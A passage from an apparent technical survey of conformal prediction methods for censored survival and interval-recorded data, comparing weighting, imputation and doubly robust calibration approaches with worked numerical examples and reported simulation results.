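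*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* describes the adaptive method as giving tighter bounds while preserving validity, but its guarantee differs from that of the fixed-threshold method. The fixed-threshold method has exact coverage, averaged over calibration sets, when c(x) is known. The adaptive method is also doubly robust, but even with perfect weights, its theorem allows coverage to fall short of the target by an amount that depends on the sample size and the largest weight. At a 90% target, with 1,000 calibration cases and no weight above 2, the theorem guarantees only about 77% coverage, with 95% probability. Guaranteeing 89% would take about 180,000 cases. Coverage was much better in the simulations, so the theorem is probably very pessimistic, but the evidence for accurate coverage in moderate samples is mostly empirical.

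### Extreme weights

Both methods divide by a probability, so they become unstable when it is close to zero for some patients. Suppose a calibration set has 500 patients from hospital A, all with enough follow-up, and 500 from hospital B, few of whom have enough.

| Share of B's patients with enough follow-up | Patients kept from B | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Share of weight placed at infinity for a new patient from B |
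|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 167 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% |
| 1/10 | 50 | 10 | 182 | 1.0% |
| 1/100 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 9.1% |

In the bottom row, 505 patients provide about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. If one of the five patients from B has the highest score, that patient's score alone determines q at a 90% target, because the other 504 patients have just under 90% of the weight. One unexpectedly early death could therefore lower the bound for every new patient. At a 95% target, new patients from B would always get a bound of zero, because more than 5% of the weight is at infinity.

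*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes a similar problem in anomaly detection, where weighted conformal methods compare a new case with normal ones. When a few calibration cases have most of the weight, the new case's share of the weight tends to rise, which limits how unusual it can appear.

The marginal guarantee still holds in the bottom row if the weights are exactly right, but it averages over calibration sets, and an analyst has only one. Pournaderi studied how far the coverage from a single calibration set typically lies from the target. If the average squared weight is finite, this error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, no matter how large the largest possible weight is. If very large weights are common enough to make that average infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. In one such setting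 covered by the theory, halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

Estimating the weights adds another risk. Each weight is the inverse of a probability, so when that probability is small, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the weight. If the true chance of enough follow-up is 1% and the estimate is 2%, the weight is half what it should be.

Candès and colleagues point out that the analyst can always deal with this by lowering c₀ until every kind of patient has a reasonable chance of enough follow-up. Analysts who use similar weights to estimate treatment effects can't do much about it, because they can't change how likely past patients were to receive each treatment. Here, if at least 20% of every kind of patient are known to have 14 days of follow-up, for example, c₀ can be 14 days and the analyst can replace any estimated probability below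 10% with 10%. But a lower c₀ limits how high the bounds can be for patients with long follow-up.

Gui and colleagues limit the bound only where follow-up is short. In the more stable version of their method, a patient's bound can't exceed the time when her estimated chance of still being under observation falls to 1/ln(n), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases this is about 14%, so no estimated weight exceeds 6.9. In two of the one-feature simulations, this limit made the bounds, which otherwise varied widely between datasets, much more stable.

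## Guaranteed lower bounds when only the first of event and censoring is seen

The methods for Type I censoring select calibration cases by their censoring time. This isn't possible under general right-censoring, because once a patient dies, nobody knows when they would have left the study.

Among 1,000 of the machines from earlier sections, lifetimes and scrapping times are independent and average 10 years each. The correct 90% lower bound on lifetime is 1.05 years. By that age, about 95 machines have recorded failures, owners have scrapped another 95, and 810 are still running. If every scrapping time were known, the analyst would keep the 900 machines whose scrapping time is at least 1.05 years, of which 90, the correct 10%, failed before that age. Owners would have scrapped the other five machines with recorded failures before 1.05 years, but the records don't show which five.

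Five machines make little difference, but the problem grows when censoring comes early. If owners scrapped machines after one year on average, 27 of the 62 recorded failures before 1.05 years wouldn't belong in the calibration set. Keeping all 62 would raise the miss rate from 10% to 17%.

Calibrating only on observed failures causes a different error. In the original example, 500 machines fail before their owners scrap them, and 95 of those (19%) fail before 1.05 years. Whether a failure is observed depends on the lifetime itself, so weights based on features can't fully correct the error.

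### Weighting the observed events

Davidov and colleagues showed that observed events can still give a safe lower bound. Their first method, focused calibration, raises the survival model's percentile until the estimated miss rate would exceed α, as the adaptive-threshold method of Gui and colleagues does. It estimates the miss rate differently:

1. On the training set, fit a classifier that predicts from the features whether the event will come before censoring. Call this probability p(x).
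2. Give each observed event in the calibration set the weight 1/p(x).
3. For each percentile, divide the total weight of events that came before the candidate bound by the total weight of all observed events.

Step 1 is an ordinary classification task, because the flag for whether the event came first is on record for everyone.

The weights restore the balance of features. In the earlier pump example, nine in ten of the pumps in corrosive water left at the start of the study, so each remaining pump in corrosive water gets a weight of 10. This lowers the bound from 0.80 years, which only 80% of pumps reach, to the correct 0.36 years.

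They don't correct for the lifetimes, but Davidov and colleagues proved that the remaining error is on the safe side. Among patients with the same features x, a death at time t goes on record only if C is later than t, and the chance of that can only fall as t grows. Early deaths are therefore at least as likely to be seen as deaths in general. For any bound q,

P(event seen and T < q | x) ≥ P(event seen | x) × P(T < q | x).

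Weighting divides both sides by P(event seen | x), which gives a miss rate at least as high as the true one, so the method tends to stop at too low a percentile. The inequality relies on conditionally independent censoring, and the bound can be too high if the sickest patients tend to withdraw.

### Adding censored cases back

Focused calibration can be very conservative. In the machine example it gives a lower bound of 0.53 years, no better than substitution. Substitution can even do better, because it uses every record and is exact when no censoring happens before the bound.

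The second method, fused calibration, chooses between the two ways of handling censored records based on a patient's features. A second classifier predicts, from the features and the flag, whether the recorded time is shorter than the candidate bound. If, among patients with the same features, censored times fall below the bound less often than observed event times, the method uses all their records with weight 1 and counts censoring times as deaths. Otherwise it uses only the observed events, with weight 1/p(x). Both options give a miss rate at least as high as the true one, so errors in the second classifier can make the bound lower than necessary but can't make it invalid.

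The table shows the bound each method would give for the machines with plenty of data. In every row, the correct bound is 1.05 years and half the records are censored.

| When owners scrap machines | Substitution (years) | Focused (years) | Fused (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at once, the rest never | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| At a constant rate | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All at 6.9 years | 1.05 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
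| First pattern for one type of machine, third for another | 0 | 0.69 | 1.05 |

The last row is for the case where machine type is a recorded feature and the types are equally common. Fused calibration then beats the other two. It can't help in the second row, because failures and scrappings are equally likely to come early.

### Simulated and real data

Davidov and colleagues tested these methods in six simulated settings with 4 to 20 features and censoring designed to resemble that of clinical trials. Every study closed at time 10, and 12% of the subjects, all with low values of one feature, left almost at once. The rest could drop out at any time. Another 5% of subjects, chosen at random, died very early. A 90% bound can miss for up to 10% of subjects, so these unpredictable deaths accounted for about half of the allowed misses.

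The survival model was a neural Cox model. Each setting had 50 trials, each with new data that included 1,000 calibration cases and 200 test cases. At a 90% target, substitution, focused calibration and fused calibration reached valid coverage in all six settings. The uncalibrated model and a method that fills in missing survival times fell short in settings 1, 3 and 4. Heavy censoring alone doesn't explain this, since setting 3 had the lowest share of censored records of all six settings, at 30%, compared with 65% in setting 1 and 72% in setting 4.

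Fused calibration gave the highest bounds of the three valid methods, most clearly in settings 2 and 6, where it beat both of the others. The two invalid methods often gave higher bounds, as expected, since a lower bound that is too high is invalid.

In another test on setting 3, the researchers varied the study's closing time. Substitution gave the same bound each time, because a later closing time doesn't affect the shortest records. Focused calibration improved as the study ran longer and recorded more late deaths, but it matched fused calibration only when there was little censoring. Fused calibration stayed valid and fairly tight at every closing time. The test had only 10 trials for each closing time.

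The researchers also used six real data sets: three on breast cancer, one on mixed cancers, one on seriously ill hospital patients and one on customers who cancel a service. Between 32% and 87% of the records in each set were censored. The true times were unknown, so they compared only the average bounds. Fused calibration roughly matched the better of focused calibration and substitution on each data set, and slightly beat both on one breast cancer set. The uncalibrated model and the imputation method gave higher bounds on some data sets, but nobody can tell from these data whether those bounds were valid.

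### Filling in the missing times

The imputation method in that comparison comes from Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*. They replace each censored time with an estimate of the survival time, rather than deleting censored patients. One estimate is the average survival time of patients who lived past the censoring time, computed from a single survival curve for the whole group. Another is based on how much each patient contributes to that curve. The analyst then calibrates as if every time had been observed.

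A single curve ignores the features, so a frail patient and a healthy one who leave the study in the same month get the same guess. Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, object that the approach depends on a good approximation of the survival distribution, which is what the analyst wants to learn.

Filling in censored lifetimes with an average also hides early failures. In the machine example, a machine scrapped at age 0.5 gets a lifetime of 10.5 years, so no scrapped machine counts as failing early. This does little harm when half the records are censored, as the 90% bound rises to 1.12 years and covers 89% of machines. With 95% censored, recorded failures make up only 5% of the data, so the 10th percentile of the filled-in lifetimes is just over 10 years, an age that only 37% of machines reach. Drawing a random lifetime from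 the correct distribution instead of using the average would avoid this error.

Sesia and Svetnik fill in the censoring times instead. They fit a censoring model by treating leaving the study as the event and death as the censoring. For each patient who died, they draw a censoring time from the model's distribution, restricted to times after the death. Patients who left the study keep their recorded censoring times. The data now look like Type I data, so the analyst can use either the fixed threshold of Candès and colleagues or the adaptive one of Gui and colleagues.

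If the censoring model is exactly right, the completed data have the same distribution as real Type I data. In the machine example, about five of the 95 early failures get a scrapping time before 1.05 years, and the analyst drops them. They may not be the five that owners would have scrapped by then, but this doesn't bias the miss rate, because the drawn scrapping time depends only on the features and the failure time.

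The last step reports the lower of the calibrated bound and the percentile that the survival model predicted before calibration. This protects against a bad censoring model, because if the survival model is accurate, its percentile is a valid bound and so is anything lower. With this step, calibration can never raise a bound above the model's prediction, so it can't fix a survival model that is too pessimistic. Sesia and Svetnik found that the step often makes little difference, because the calibrated bound is often already the lower one.

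The method is doubly robust only in the limit of large samples. The proof for the case where the censoring model is accurate requires the error in the imputed distribution, multiplied by the size of the calibration set, to shrink to zero. If that error falls as one over the square root of the number of training cases, the training set must grow faster than the square of the calibration set's size. Sesia and Svetnik also derive finite-sample bounds but describe them as too loose to be useful in practice. In their experiments, the method did about as well as Qi and colleagues' imputation method when the survival model was already nearly valid, and its coverage was more reliable in harder cases.

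### Weighting each event by when it happened

Focused calibration gives two patients with the same features the same weight, even if one died in the first week and the other in the tenth year. Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets for Right-Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, instead weight each observed death by one over the probability that a patient with those features would still be under observation at that time. If that probability is one quarter at ten years, a death at ten years counts four times, because it also represents three similar deaths that were not observed.

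In symbols, with G(t | x) for the probability that C is at least t given features x,

P(T ≥ L(X)) = E[ 1{event seen and T ≥ L(X)} / G(T | X) ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Under conditionally independent censoring this is an equality, so the weights remove the caution that focused calibration leaves. In the machine example, a failure at 0.5 years has a weight of 1.05 and one at 10 years a weight of 2.7. The 95 early failures have a total weight of 100 out of 1,000, which gives the correct bound of 1.05 years.

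Estimation is harder here because a classifier for the flag is no longer enough, and the analyst needs the whole curve G for every kind of patient. The equality also requires that every possible time of death has some chance of being seen. A study with a single closing date violates this if some patients outlive it. If every machine's observation ended at 6.9 years, no weights could represent the half that last longer. The weighted method, which divides by the total weight of the observed failures, would then give a lower bound of 0.51 years.

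Weighting also wastes information in the censored records by using them only to estimate G. For example, a patient who left the study after 20 months certainly outlived a 12-month bound. Farina and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses the survival model to estimate each censored patient's probability of outliving the candidate bound, given survival up to censoring. For the patient who left after 20 months, this probability is 1. For one who left after 6 months, it is the predicted probability of surviving 12 months divided by the predicted probability of surviving 6.

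The correction averages zero if the censoring curve is right, whatever the survival model predicts, and it cancels the error from a wrong censoring curve if the survival model is right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, so an error of about 0.1 in each leads to an error of about 0.01. The exact formula also involves errors in how fast the curves change over time, which are harder to keep small.

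Farina and colleagues ran three simulations, each with 100 data sets of 1,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases. In the first, about 30% of the records were censored, independently of the features, and a Cox model was correct for survival. The weighted and corrected methods both had coverage close to the 90% target, as did bounds read directly from a flexible survival model. In the second, with 100 features and about 70% censored, a Cox model was wrong. They used the same type of model for survival and censoring, so when they chose Cox, both models were wrong, double robustness gave no protection, and both methods performed poorly. With random forests or a combination of several models, coverage was close to 90%, especially for the corrected method. The third simulation, with about 62% censored and more relevant features, gave similar results.

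They then studied 1,240 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, of whom 191 died during follow-up. Coverage, estimated with censoring weights, averaged slightly above 90% for the weighted method and slightly below 90% for the corrected one. These estimates also depend on a censoring model, and with so few deaths, small deviations from 90% are hard to interpret.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

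These methods offer two kinds of guarantee, and the difference matters to anyone who calibrates only once. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 fully observed calibration cases and a 90% target, the coverage from any one set typically differs from that average by about one percentage point, and nearly half of all sets give less than 90%. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the bounds for years keeps the coverage of that one set.

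A high-probability guarantee, also called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, specifies both a coverage level and a confidence level. For example, 90% coverage with 95% confidence means that at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a bound whose true coverage is 90% or more. With 1,000 fully observed cases, the analyst can meet this guarantee by letting only about 85 cases fall below the bound instead of 100. This lowers the bound slightly and raises average coverage to about 91.5%.

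With censored data, the known guarantees of this kind subtract an error term from the coverage. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, coverage is at least 90% minus a shortfall that depends on the errors in the weights, the largest weight and the size of the calibration set. Even in the easiest case, where every weight is known to be 1, the shortfall for 1,000 calibration cases is 15 points, so the guarantee is only 75%. Farina and colleagues prove a similar result with an unspecified constant. Both methods accept a candidate as soon as its estimated coverage reaches 90%, with no margin for chance. Therefore, even where focused calibration is exactly right, as in the first row of the earlier table, nearly half of all data sets would give slightly less than 90% coverage. Davidov's methods look safer than this in simulations, mostly because they tend to overestimate the miss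 rate.

Si and Qiu (2025), in *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data*, put the error term in the confidence level rather than the coverage level. As the data grow, the share of data sets that give at least 90% coverage approaches 95%. They argue that this is better for safety-critical uses, even though the bounds may be slightly conservative.

Their method estimates the coverage of each candidate bound, using a correction much like that of Farina and colleagues, and the standard error of that estimate. It accepts a candidate only if the estimated coverage minus 1.645 standard errors is at least 90%. If all cases were fully observed, the estimated coverage would have to be at least about 91.5% with 1,000 calibration cases and about 94% with 100. Censoring usually increases the standard error, which widens this margin.

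This guarantee requires both the survival model and the censoring model to become accurate as the data grow, because a wrong model can make the standard error wrong. Only a simpler version of the method, which drops the margin and aims at average coverage, is doubly robust.

Si and Qiu ran six simulated settings taken from Gui and colleagues, with 200 data sets for each sample size. They tested samples of 200 to 1,000 with one feature and up to 8,000 with ten. Real coverage should reach 90% in 95% of data sets. The share that did was too low with small samples or ten features, but it rose steadily to the target as the sample grew.

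In a separate comparison of average coverage, all the methods had access to the true censoring times. The simpler version of Si and Qiu's method had the most stable coverage. The adaptive-threshold methods of Gui and colleagues met the coverage target in the two simplest settings but fell clearly short in two others, which seems to conflict with the good results in the original study. Si and Qiu attribute the difference to the censoring model, a Cox model that fitted poorly in those settings. Adaptive thresholds depend on this model more than the corrected estimate does.

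They also used the mobile app data from the study by Gui and colleagues, this time to predict when each user's ninth active day would start. They artificially censored the records after 11 or 12 days, which hid about 36% of the true times but left them available for checking. All methods had 90% average coverage and similar bounds. The share of data sets with at least 90% coverage again reached its target only as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000.

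In *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that PAC-type guarantees are only approximate. They use a different weighting to get an exact guarantee for bounds on survival under each of several treatments. This guarantee requires that, given the features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how patients would fare. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* recalibrates bounds during follow-up so that they hold among patients who are still event-free at a chosen time.

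### What each method needs

All the methods below start from a survival model, and all except substitution assume conditionally independent censoring or something close to it. The last column follows from how each method works.

| Method | What the analyst must also estimate | Guarantee | Effect of heavy censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Nothing | Finite-sample, with a shortfall that shrinks with more data | Valid, but the bound is very low if much of the censoring is early |
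| Focused calibration | The chance that the event is seen | Finite-sample formula, but loose | Weights become large and hard to estimate, and bounds can be very low |
| Fused calibration | The same, plus which records to include | Same as focused | Same problem with weights, unless it falls back on substitution |
| Filling in survival times | A survival curve for the whole group | Depends on the guesses being good | Most calibration times are guesses, so the bound can be far too high |
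| Filling in censoring times | The full distribution of C | Large samples, doubly robust | Few cases have long enough follow-up, so bounds are low or unstable |
| Weighting by time of death, with correction | The chance of still being observed at each time | Large samples, high probability up to a small shortfall, doubly robust | A few late deaths get very large weights |
| Corrected estimate with a safety margin | The same | Large samples, high probability, both models must be accurate | The margin widens, and the stated confidence may fail in small samples |

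When most patients are censored before an event, their censoring times are recorded, so the censoring model has plenty of data and few censoring times need to be filled in. Events are scarce, however. The arthritis study had only 191 deaths for training, calibration and testing.

In practice, the large weights need a limit. Davidov and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the estimated chance that an event is seen. Si and Qiu cap each patient's bound at the time when the estimated chance of still being observed falls to 0.1%. That cap allows weights of up to 1,000, so it is much looser than the one Gui and colleagues use.

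The published experiments don't show which method is best. Davidov and colleagues compared theirs with substitution, an uncalibrated model and imputed survival times. Farina and colleagues compared theirs mainly with the two shortcuts, and Si and Qiu with methods for Type I censoring. A team with few events and doubts about its censoring model has the most reason to start with fused calibration, because that method's errors tend to lower the bound as long as the weights are reasonable. With several thousand cases and flexible models for both survival and censoring, the corrected estimates should give higher bounds, and Si and Qiu's margin is the better choice if the team will calibrate only once.

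## Two-sided intervals and targets known only as a range

The methods for right-censored data in the last two sections give only a lower bound. A manufacturer deciding how long to stock spare parts needs an upper bound, which is much harder to justify.

### Why the upper end is harder

Among 1,000 of the machines from earlier sections, about 95 have a recorded failure before the correct 90% lower bound of 1.05 years, and none of them has a censoring weight above 1.11. Only about five have a recorded failure after the correct upper bound of 23.0 years, because owners scrap nearly all the long-lived machines before they fail. Each of those five has a weight of at least 10. One extra late recorded failure can move the estimated upper bound by a year or more.

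If follow-up ends before the 90th percentile of lifetimes, weighting can't help. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes and Marandon, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which observation stops at the same time c₀ for everyone. The data then contain no information about how long survivors last after c₀, so the only upper bound that is valid for every distribution of lifetimes is infinity. A lower bound is still possible, because c₀ is a safe value for anyone who reaches it.

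To get a finite upper bound, an analyst therefore has to assume a shape for the tail, give upper bounds only to some cases, or change the target to one that can be determined from the records.

### Resampling the observed deaths

*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* builds two-sided intervals from any survival model. For a 90% target, the method works like this:

1. Weight each observed death by when it happened, as the method of Farina and colleagues does.
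2. Resample the patients with replacement, and refit the survival model to the new sample.
3. Draw one observed death, with probability proportional to its weight. Note the probability that the refitted model gave this patient of living past her actual time of death.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the noted probabilities.
5. For a new patient, report the times at which her survival curve, from the model fitted to the original data, falls to those two percentiles.

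If the model is right, the noted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their 5th and 95th percentiles are 5% and 95% and the interval matches the model's own. If the model predicts deaths too early, many patients outlive its predictions and the noted probabilities cluster near zero. The 5th percentile might then be 1%, which moves the upper end of the interval out to the time by which the model predicts 99% of such patients will have died.

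The coverage guarantee holds only in large samples and only if the censoring model is correct. In one simulation, censoring depended on the features but the weights did not account for this. Coverage fell to about 85% for Weibull lifetimes, whose failure rate steadily rises or falls with age, but stayed near 90% for lognormal lifetimes.

The main simulations had 2,000 training cases each. With 15% of the records censored, the calibrated intervals covered 89% to 90% of lifetimes whichever survival model they started from. With 50% censored, the choice of model mattered a great deal:

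| Method (90% target, 50% censored) | Coverage, Weibull lifetimes | Average length | Coverage, lognormal lifetimes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, lognormal model | 89% | 50.9 | 89% | 137.3 |
| Calibrated, Weibull model | 89% | 50.4 | 89% | 136.4 |
| Calibrated, Cox model | 85% | 3.9 | 72% | 1.0 |
| Cox model without calibration | 58% | 3.6 | 56% | 1.1 |

The Cox model's survival curve stops at the last observed failure, so its intervals do too. The lognormal and Weibull models extend the curve with a formula, which makes their intervals over a hundred times as long as the Cox model's for lognormal lifetimes. Each of these two models kept its coverage when the data came from the other distribution. But both distributions have smooth tails, and calibration can't correct a formula in a region with no observed failures. The paper recommends a model with a formula when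 censoring is heavy. It also offers the more cautious option of predicting the lifetime or the last observed failure time, whichever is shorter. All the calibrated versions had 90% coverage for that target, but an interval that ends at the last observed failure time gives no upper limit on the lifetime itself.

The paper's breast cancer example shows why doctors might want the upper end anyway. For a 55-year-old white patient with a particular type of tumor and no other illnesses, the lognormal model's 90% interval was 8.5 to 69.2 months with surgery, chemotherapy and radiation, and 3.6 to 29.3 months with surgery alone. The lower ends differ by about five months and the upper ends by about 40. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, so part of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of patients. With 65% of the survival times censored, the upper ends also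 depend heavily on the model. For the full treatment, the Cox model gave an upper end of 79.5 months, about ten months more than the lognormal model.

### Upper bounds for some cases only

Holmes and Marandon avoid assumptions about both the tail and the censoring by giving an upper bound only to cases that closely resemble the uncensored ones. At a 90% target, their method has three parts:

- A classifier estimates from the features how likely a case is to have its event observed. A new case qualifies for a two-sided interval only if it scores higher than about 95% of the censored calibration cases. With 200 censored cases, at most nine may score as high as the new one.
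- Qualifying cases get a two-sided interval calibrated at 95% on the uncensored cases.
- All other cases get only a lower bound, calibrated at 95%. Substitution is good enough for this.

The guarantee follows from adding the possible errors. If a new patient would have had an observed death in the study, she is exchangeable with the uncensored calibration patients, so her two-sided interval misses with probability at most 5%. If she would have been censored, the chance that she wrongly qualifies is at most 5%, and the proof counts every such case as a miss. Either way the risk is at most 5%, and the lower bounds add at most another 5%. The argument does not depend on why patients left the study.

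This guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can fall short among those that receive an upper bound. In the machine example, scrapping has nothing to do with a machine's features, so the classifier can't separate censored from uncensored machines, and about 5% qualify for an upper bound by chance. Their intervals, calibrated on the short lifetimes of machines with recorded failures, run from 0.13 to 18.4 years and cover only 83% of lifetimes instead of the intended 95%. Holmes and Marandon advise testing whether the features separate censored from uncensored cases before using the method.

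The simulations used 400 or 800 cases for training and calibration together, with 30% or 50% of the records censored. Only 10% to 20% of new cases got a finite upper bound. At a 90% target, coverage for those cases averaged 88% to 94%, depending on the settings, while coverage for cases with only a lower bound was 98% to 100%. A competing method, which reweights the uncensored cases with an estimated censoring curve, covered only 65% to 87% of the cases to which it gave finite upper bounds.

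On four sets of medical records, with 32% to 58% of the times censored, neither method consistently gave more patients an upper bound. Both gave few patients an upper bound on a breast cancer set that combined two studies with different lengths of follow-up. Holmes and Marandon think the difference in follow-up is the reason, since a patient's features don't show which study she would have been in. They recommend a lower bound alone when censoring is heavy. The patients who do get an upper bound are mostly those at high risk, who tend to die while the study is still running.

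### Targets recorded as a range

Survey respondents who won't give their exact income may still choose a bracket, so the target has known lower and upper limits. *Prediction sets and conformal inference with censored outcomes* (de Paula, Tamer and Liu, 2025) developed prediction sets for such data, and Liu and colleagues extended the work in 2026.

When targets are fully observed, the shortest set with 90% coverage is made up of the most likely values, added until their total probability reaches 90%. This doesn't work when incomes are recorded in brackets, because the data don't show which values within a bracket are most likely. The people who chose "$30,000 to $45,000" might all earn $31,000, or all earn $44,000. A valid set has to reach 90% coverage under every distribution of incomes that fits the records. Liu and colleagues proved that a set's lowest possible coverage is the share of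 people whose whole recorded range lies inside it, because if part of a range lies outside the set, the hidden income could be in that part. The shortest valid set is therefore the shortest one that contains the whole range for 90% of people.

Suppose 100 people with the same features report these incomes:

| Income bracket (thousands of dollars) | People |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 5 |
| 15 to 30 | 20 |
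| 30 to 45 | 35 |
| 45 to 60 | 25 |
| 60 to 400 | 15 |

For 80% coverage, the shortest set runs from 15 to 60, which contains the whole bracket for 80 people. For 90%, it has to run from 15 to 400, because only 85 people are outside the top bracket. An analyst who entered 80 as a guess for everyone in the top bracket would get an interval from 15 to 80. If all 15 of those people earn more than 80, that interval's real coverage is only 80%.

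The 80% set is also unstable. Another sample from the same population would often have only 79 people in the three middle brackets, and the shortest set would then jump to 0 to 60. More data doesn't fix this when the true share is exactly 80%. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the estimated coverage fall slightly short of the target, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

### Covering the range and covering the value

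Covering the recorded range is a stricter test than covering the hidden value, so the share of recorded ranges that a set contains is a lower bound on its coverage of hidden values. A set from 20 to 60 contains the whole bracket for 60 of the 100 people. It may also contain the incomes of some or all of the 20 people in the 15-to-30 bracket, so its coverage of true incomes is between 60% and 80%.

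Liu and colleagues build a conformal method on this floor. A model first predicts an interval from t₀ to t₁ for each calibration case, and the score measures how far the recorded range, from y₁ to y₂, sticks out of it:

score = max(t₀ − y₁, y₂ − t₁).

If the model predicts 28 to 57, a person in the 45-to-60 bracket has a score of 3 and one in the 15-to-30 bracket has a score of 13. A person in the 30-to-45 bracket has a score of −2, because that bracket lies inside the predicted interval, 2 from its nearer end. An exact income is treated as a range of zero width. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction. If q is 3, the new interval runs from 25 to 60, and a negative q would make the interval narrower than the model's prediction.

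The interval contains the new case's whole range with at least the stated probability, so it contains the true value with at least that probability too. This holds for any sample size and any model, provided that the cases are independent draws from one population and every true value lies inside its recorded range. People may choose a bracket for any reason, including to avoid revealing a high income.

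The method can also return several separate intervals when targets fall into clusters. In simulations with two clusters, these sets of intervals had coverage close to 90% and were smaller than single intervals from quantile regression.

### Incomes and advertised salaries

Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 2023 Current Population Survey, which asks Americans about their work and income. Their sample was 39,333 employed citizens aged 18 to 65, about 22% of whom gave a range for at least part of their income. For anyone who reported more than $60,000 without giving a figure, they set the upper limit at $400,000. For comparison, they built intervals from the survey's imputed incomes, which come from similar people in the same bracket.

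They computed coverage on held-out people for 16 combinations of education and work experience. At a 90% target, their intervals contained 89% to 92% of the recorded incomes and ranges, while the intervals from imputed incomes contained 77% to 86%. These figures are lower bounds on coverage of true incomes, so the imputed intervals may still cover at least 90% of them. For example, an interval that ends at $270,000 counts as a miss for anyone recorded as "$60,000 to $400,000", although most such people probably earn less than $270,000.

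The stronger guarantee also makes the upper end less useful. For people with 16 years of education and 20 years of experience, the 90% interval ran from about $18,700 to $425,500, which is above the highest income the analysis allows. The interval from imputed incomes had almost the same lower end but stopped at $270,800. As in the small example, the width comes mostly from the top bracket, and splitting that bracket further in the survey would probably shorten the intervals more than a better model would.

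Job advertisements give narrower ranges. Of 19,385 British IT jobs advertised in early 2022, 7,742 stated a salary, and 64% of those gave a range. In six large cities, the lower ends of the 90% intervals lay between £15,800 and £22,600, while the upper ends ranged from £110,000 in Birmingham to £180,100 in London. The intervals are wide more because the jobs differ than because the records are imprecise. They describe only advertisements that state a salary, and employers who leave it out may pay differently.

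### Measurements with a limit at each end

For instruments with both a lower and an upper detection limit, *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* models the true value with a normal distribution, fitted with the Tobit likelihood. The recorded value then has positive probability at each limit and a smooth density in between. The prediction set contains every recorded value whose probability or density is above a threshold set on held-out data. This set can be an ordinary interval, an interval plus "above the upper limit", or "above the upper limit" alone.

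This method covers the recorded value, not the hidden true value. A set that includes "above the upper limit" is correct for any true value beyond that limit. Covering the true value in the same way would require an interval with no upper end. The threshold compares a probability at the limits with a density between them, so changing the measurement unit can change which values the method keeps.

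The paper also handles the common case where chemists train a model on ordinary compounds and then use it on a batch chosen for high potency. It assumes label shift, meaning that the mix of true potencies changes but compounds of a given potency have the same features as before. It also assumes that the change is exponential, so each extra unit of potency multiplies a compound's relative frequency by the same factor. The method weights each calibration case by how much more common its recorded value is in the new batch. If 10% of calibration compounds and 30% of the new ones are above the upper limit, each calibration compound recorded at that limit counts three times.

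Censoring complicates these weights. Compounds above the limit in the new batch are probably further above it than those in the calibration set, so their features differ too. The label-shift assumption can therefore hold for the true values but fail for the recorded ones, and the correct weight at a limit depends on the compound's features. The guarantee is exact only with the correct weights, but the practical version uses a single weight for each limit. In the simulations, this simplification changed overall coverage by less than a percentage point.

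All the experiments used simulated data, and the method was given the true predictive distribution. With a strong shift toward high values, the version with exact weights had 90.1% coverage overall, but the coverage was very uneven:

| Recorded value | Approximate share of new cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | 66% | 99% |
| Between the limits | 34% | 73% |
| Below the lower limit | 0.1% | 6% |

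The 73% is more serious than the 6%, which affects very few compounds, because it means that more than a quarter of the compounds the instrument can measure exactly fall outside their sets. A version that weighted the cases but didn't adjust the predictions to the new batch had 93% coverage between the limits and 89% above the upper one. Its sets were about two-thirds larger, which may be acceptable to a chemist who needs the exact readings.

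### Intervals that change as the record grows

An interval calculated at the start becomes outdated even if nothing unexpected happens. If machines fail at a constant rate and the correct 90% interval for a new one is 0.51 to 30.0 years, only 63% of those still running at 20 years fail before 30. The correct interval for a 20-year-old machine is 20.5 to 50.0 years. New test results and relapses can also make a patient's interval narrower.

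*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* builds intervals for people who are still event-free at a chosen decision time. It fits a model that uses each person's history up to that time, starts with a narrow interval around the model's median, and widens it until the weighted share of observed later events inside it reaches 90%. The weights come from a censoring model that also uses the history.

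The chance of leaving the study may therefore depend on everything recorded so far, as long as it doesn't depend on what happens later. If patients withdraw after a recorded relapse, the history-aware weights can correct for it, unlike Mao's method for life-history data. But the upper end of the interval is still undermined if some patients outlive the study's closing date. The guarantee is approximate, and it weakens at late decision times, when few people remain.

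In simulations with 32% to 54% of the records censored, coverage was close to 90% at all three decision times. At time 3, the median interval was 5% to 23% shorter than those of methods that used only enrollment features, and at time 6 it was 34% to 75% shorter. Coverage fell below the target when the censoring model was wrong. Extending the interval to also contain the survival model's own 90% interval can correct this. The extended interval is valid if either model is accurate, but it is often too wide.

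The paper also tested 80% intervals on 929 patients with colon cancer and 312 with a liver disease. At five years, the median interval was 13% to 60% shorter than with the alternatives for colon cancer and 9% to 22% shorter for the liver disease. Estimated coverage was close to 80%, but that estimate also relies on censoring weights.

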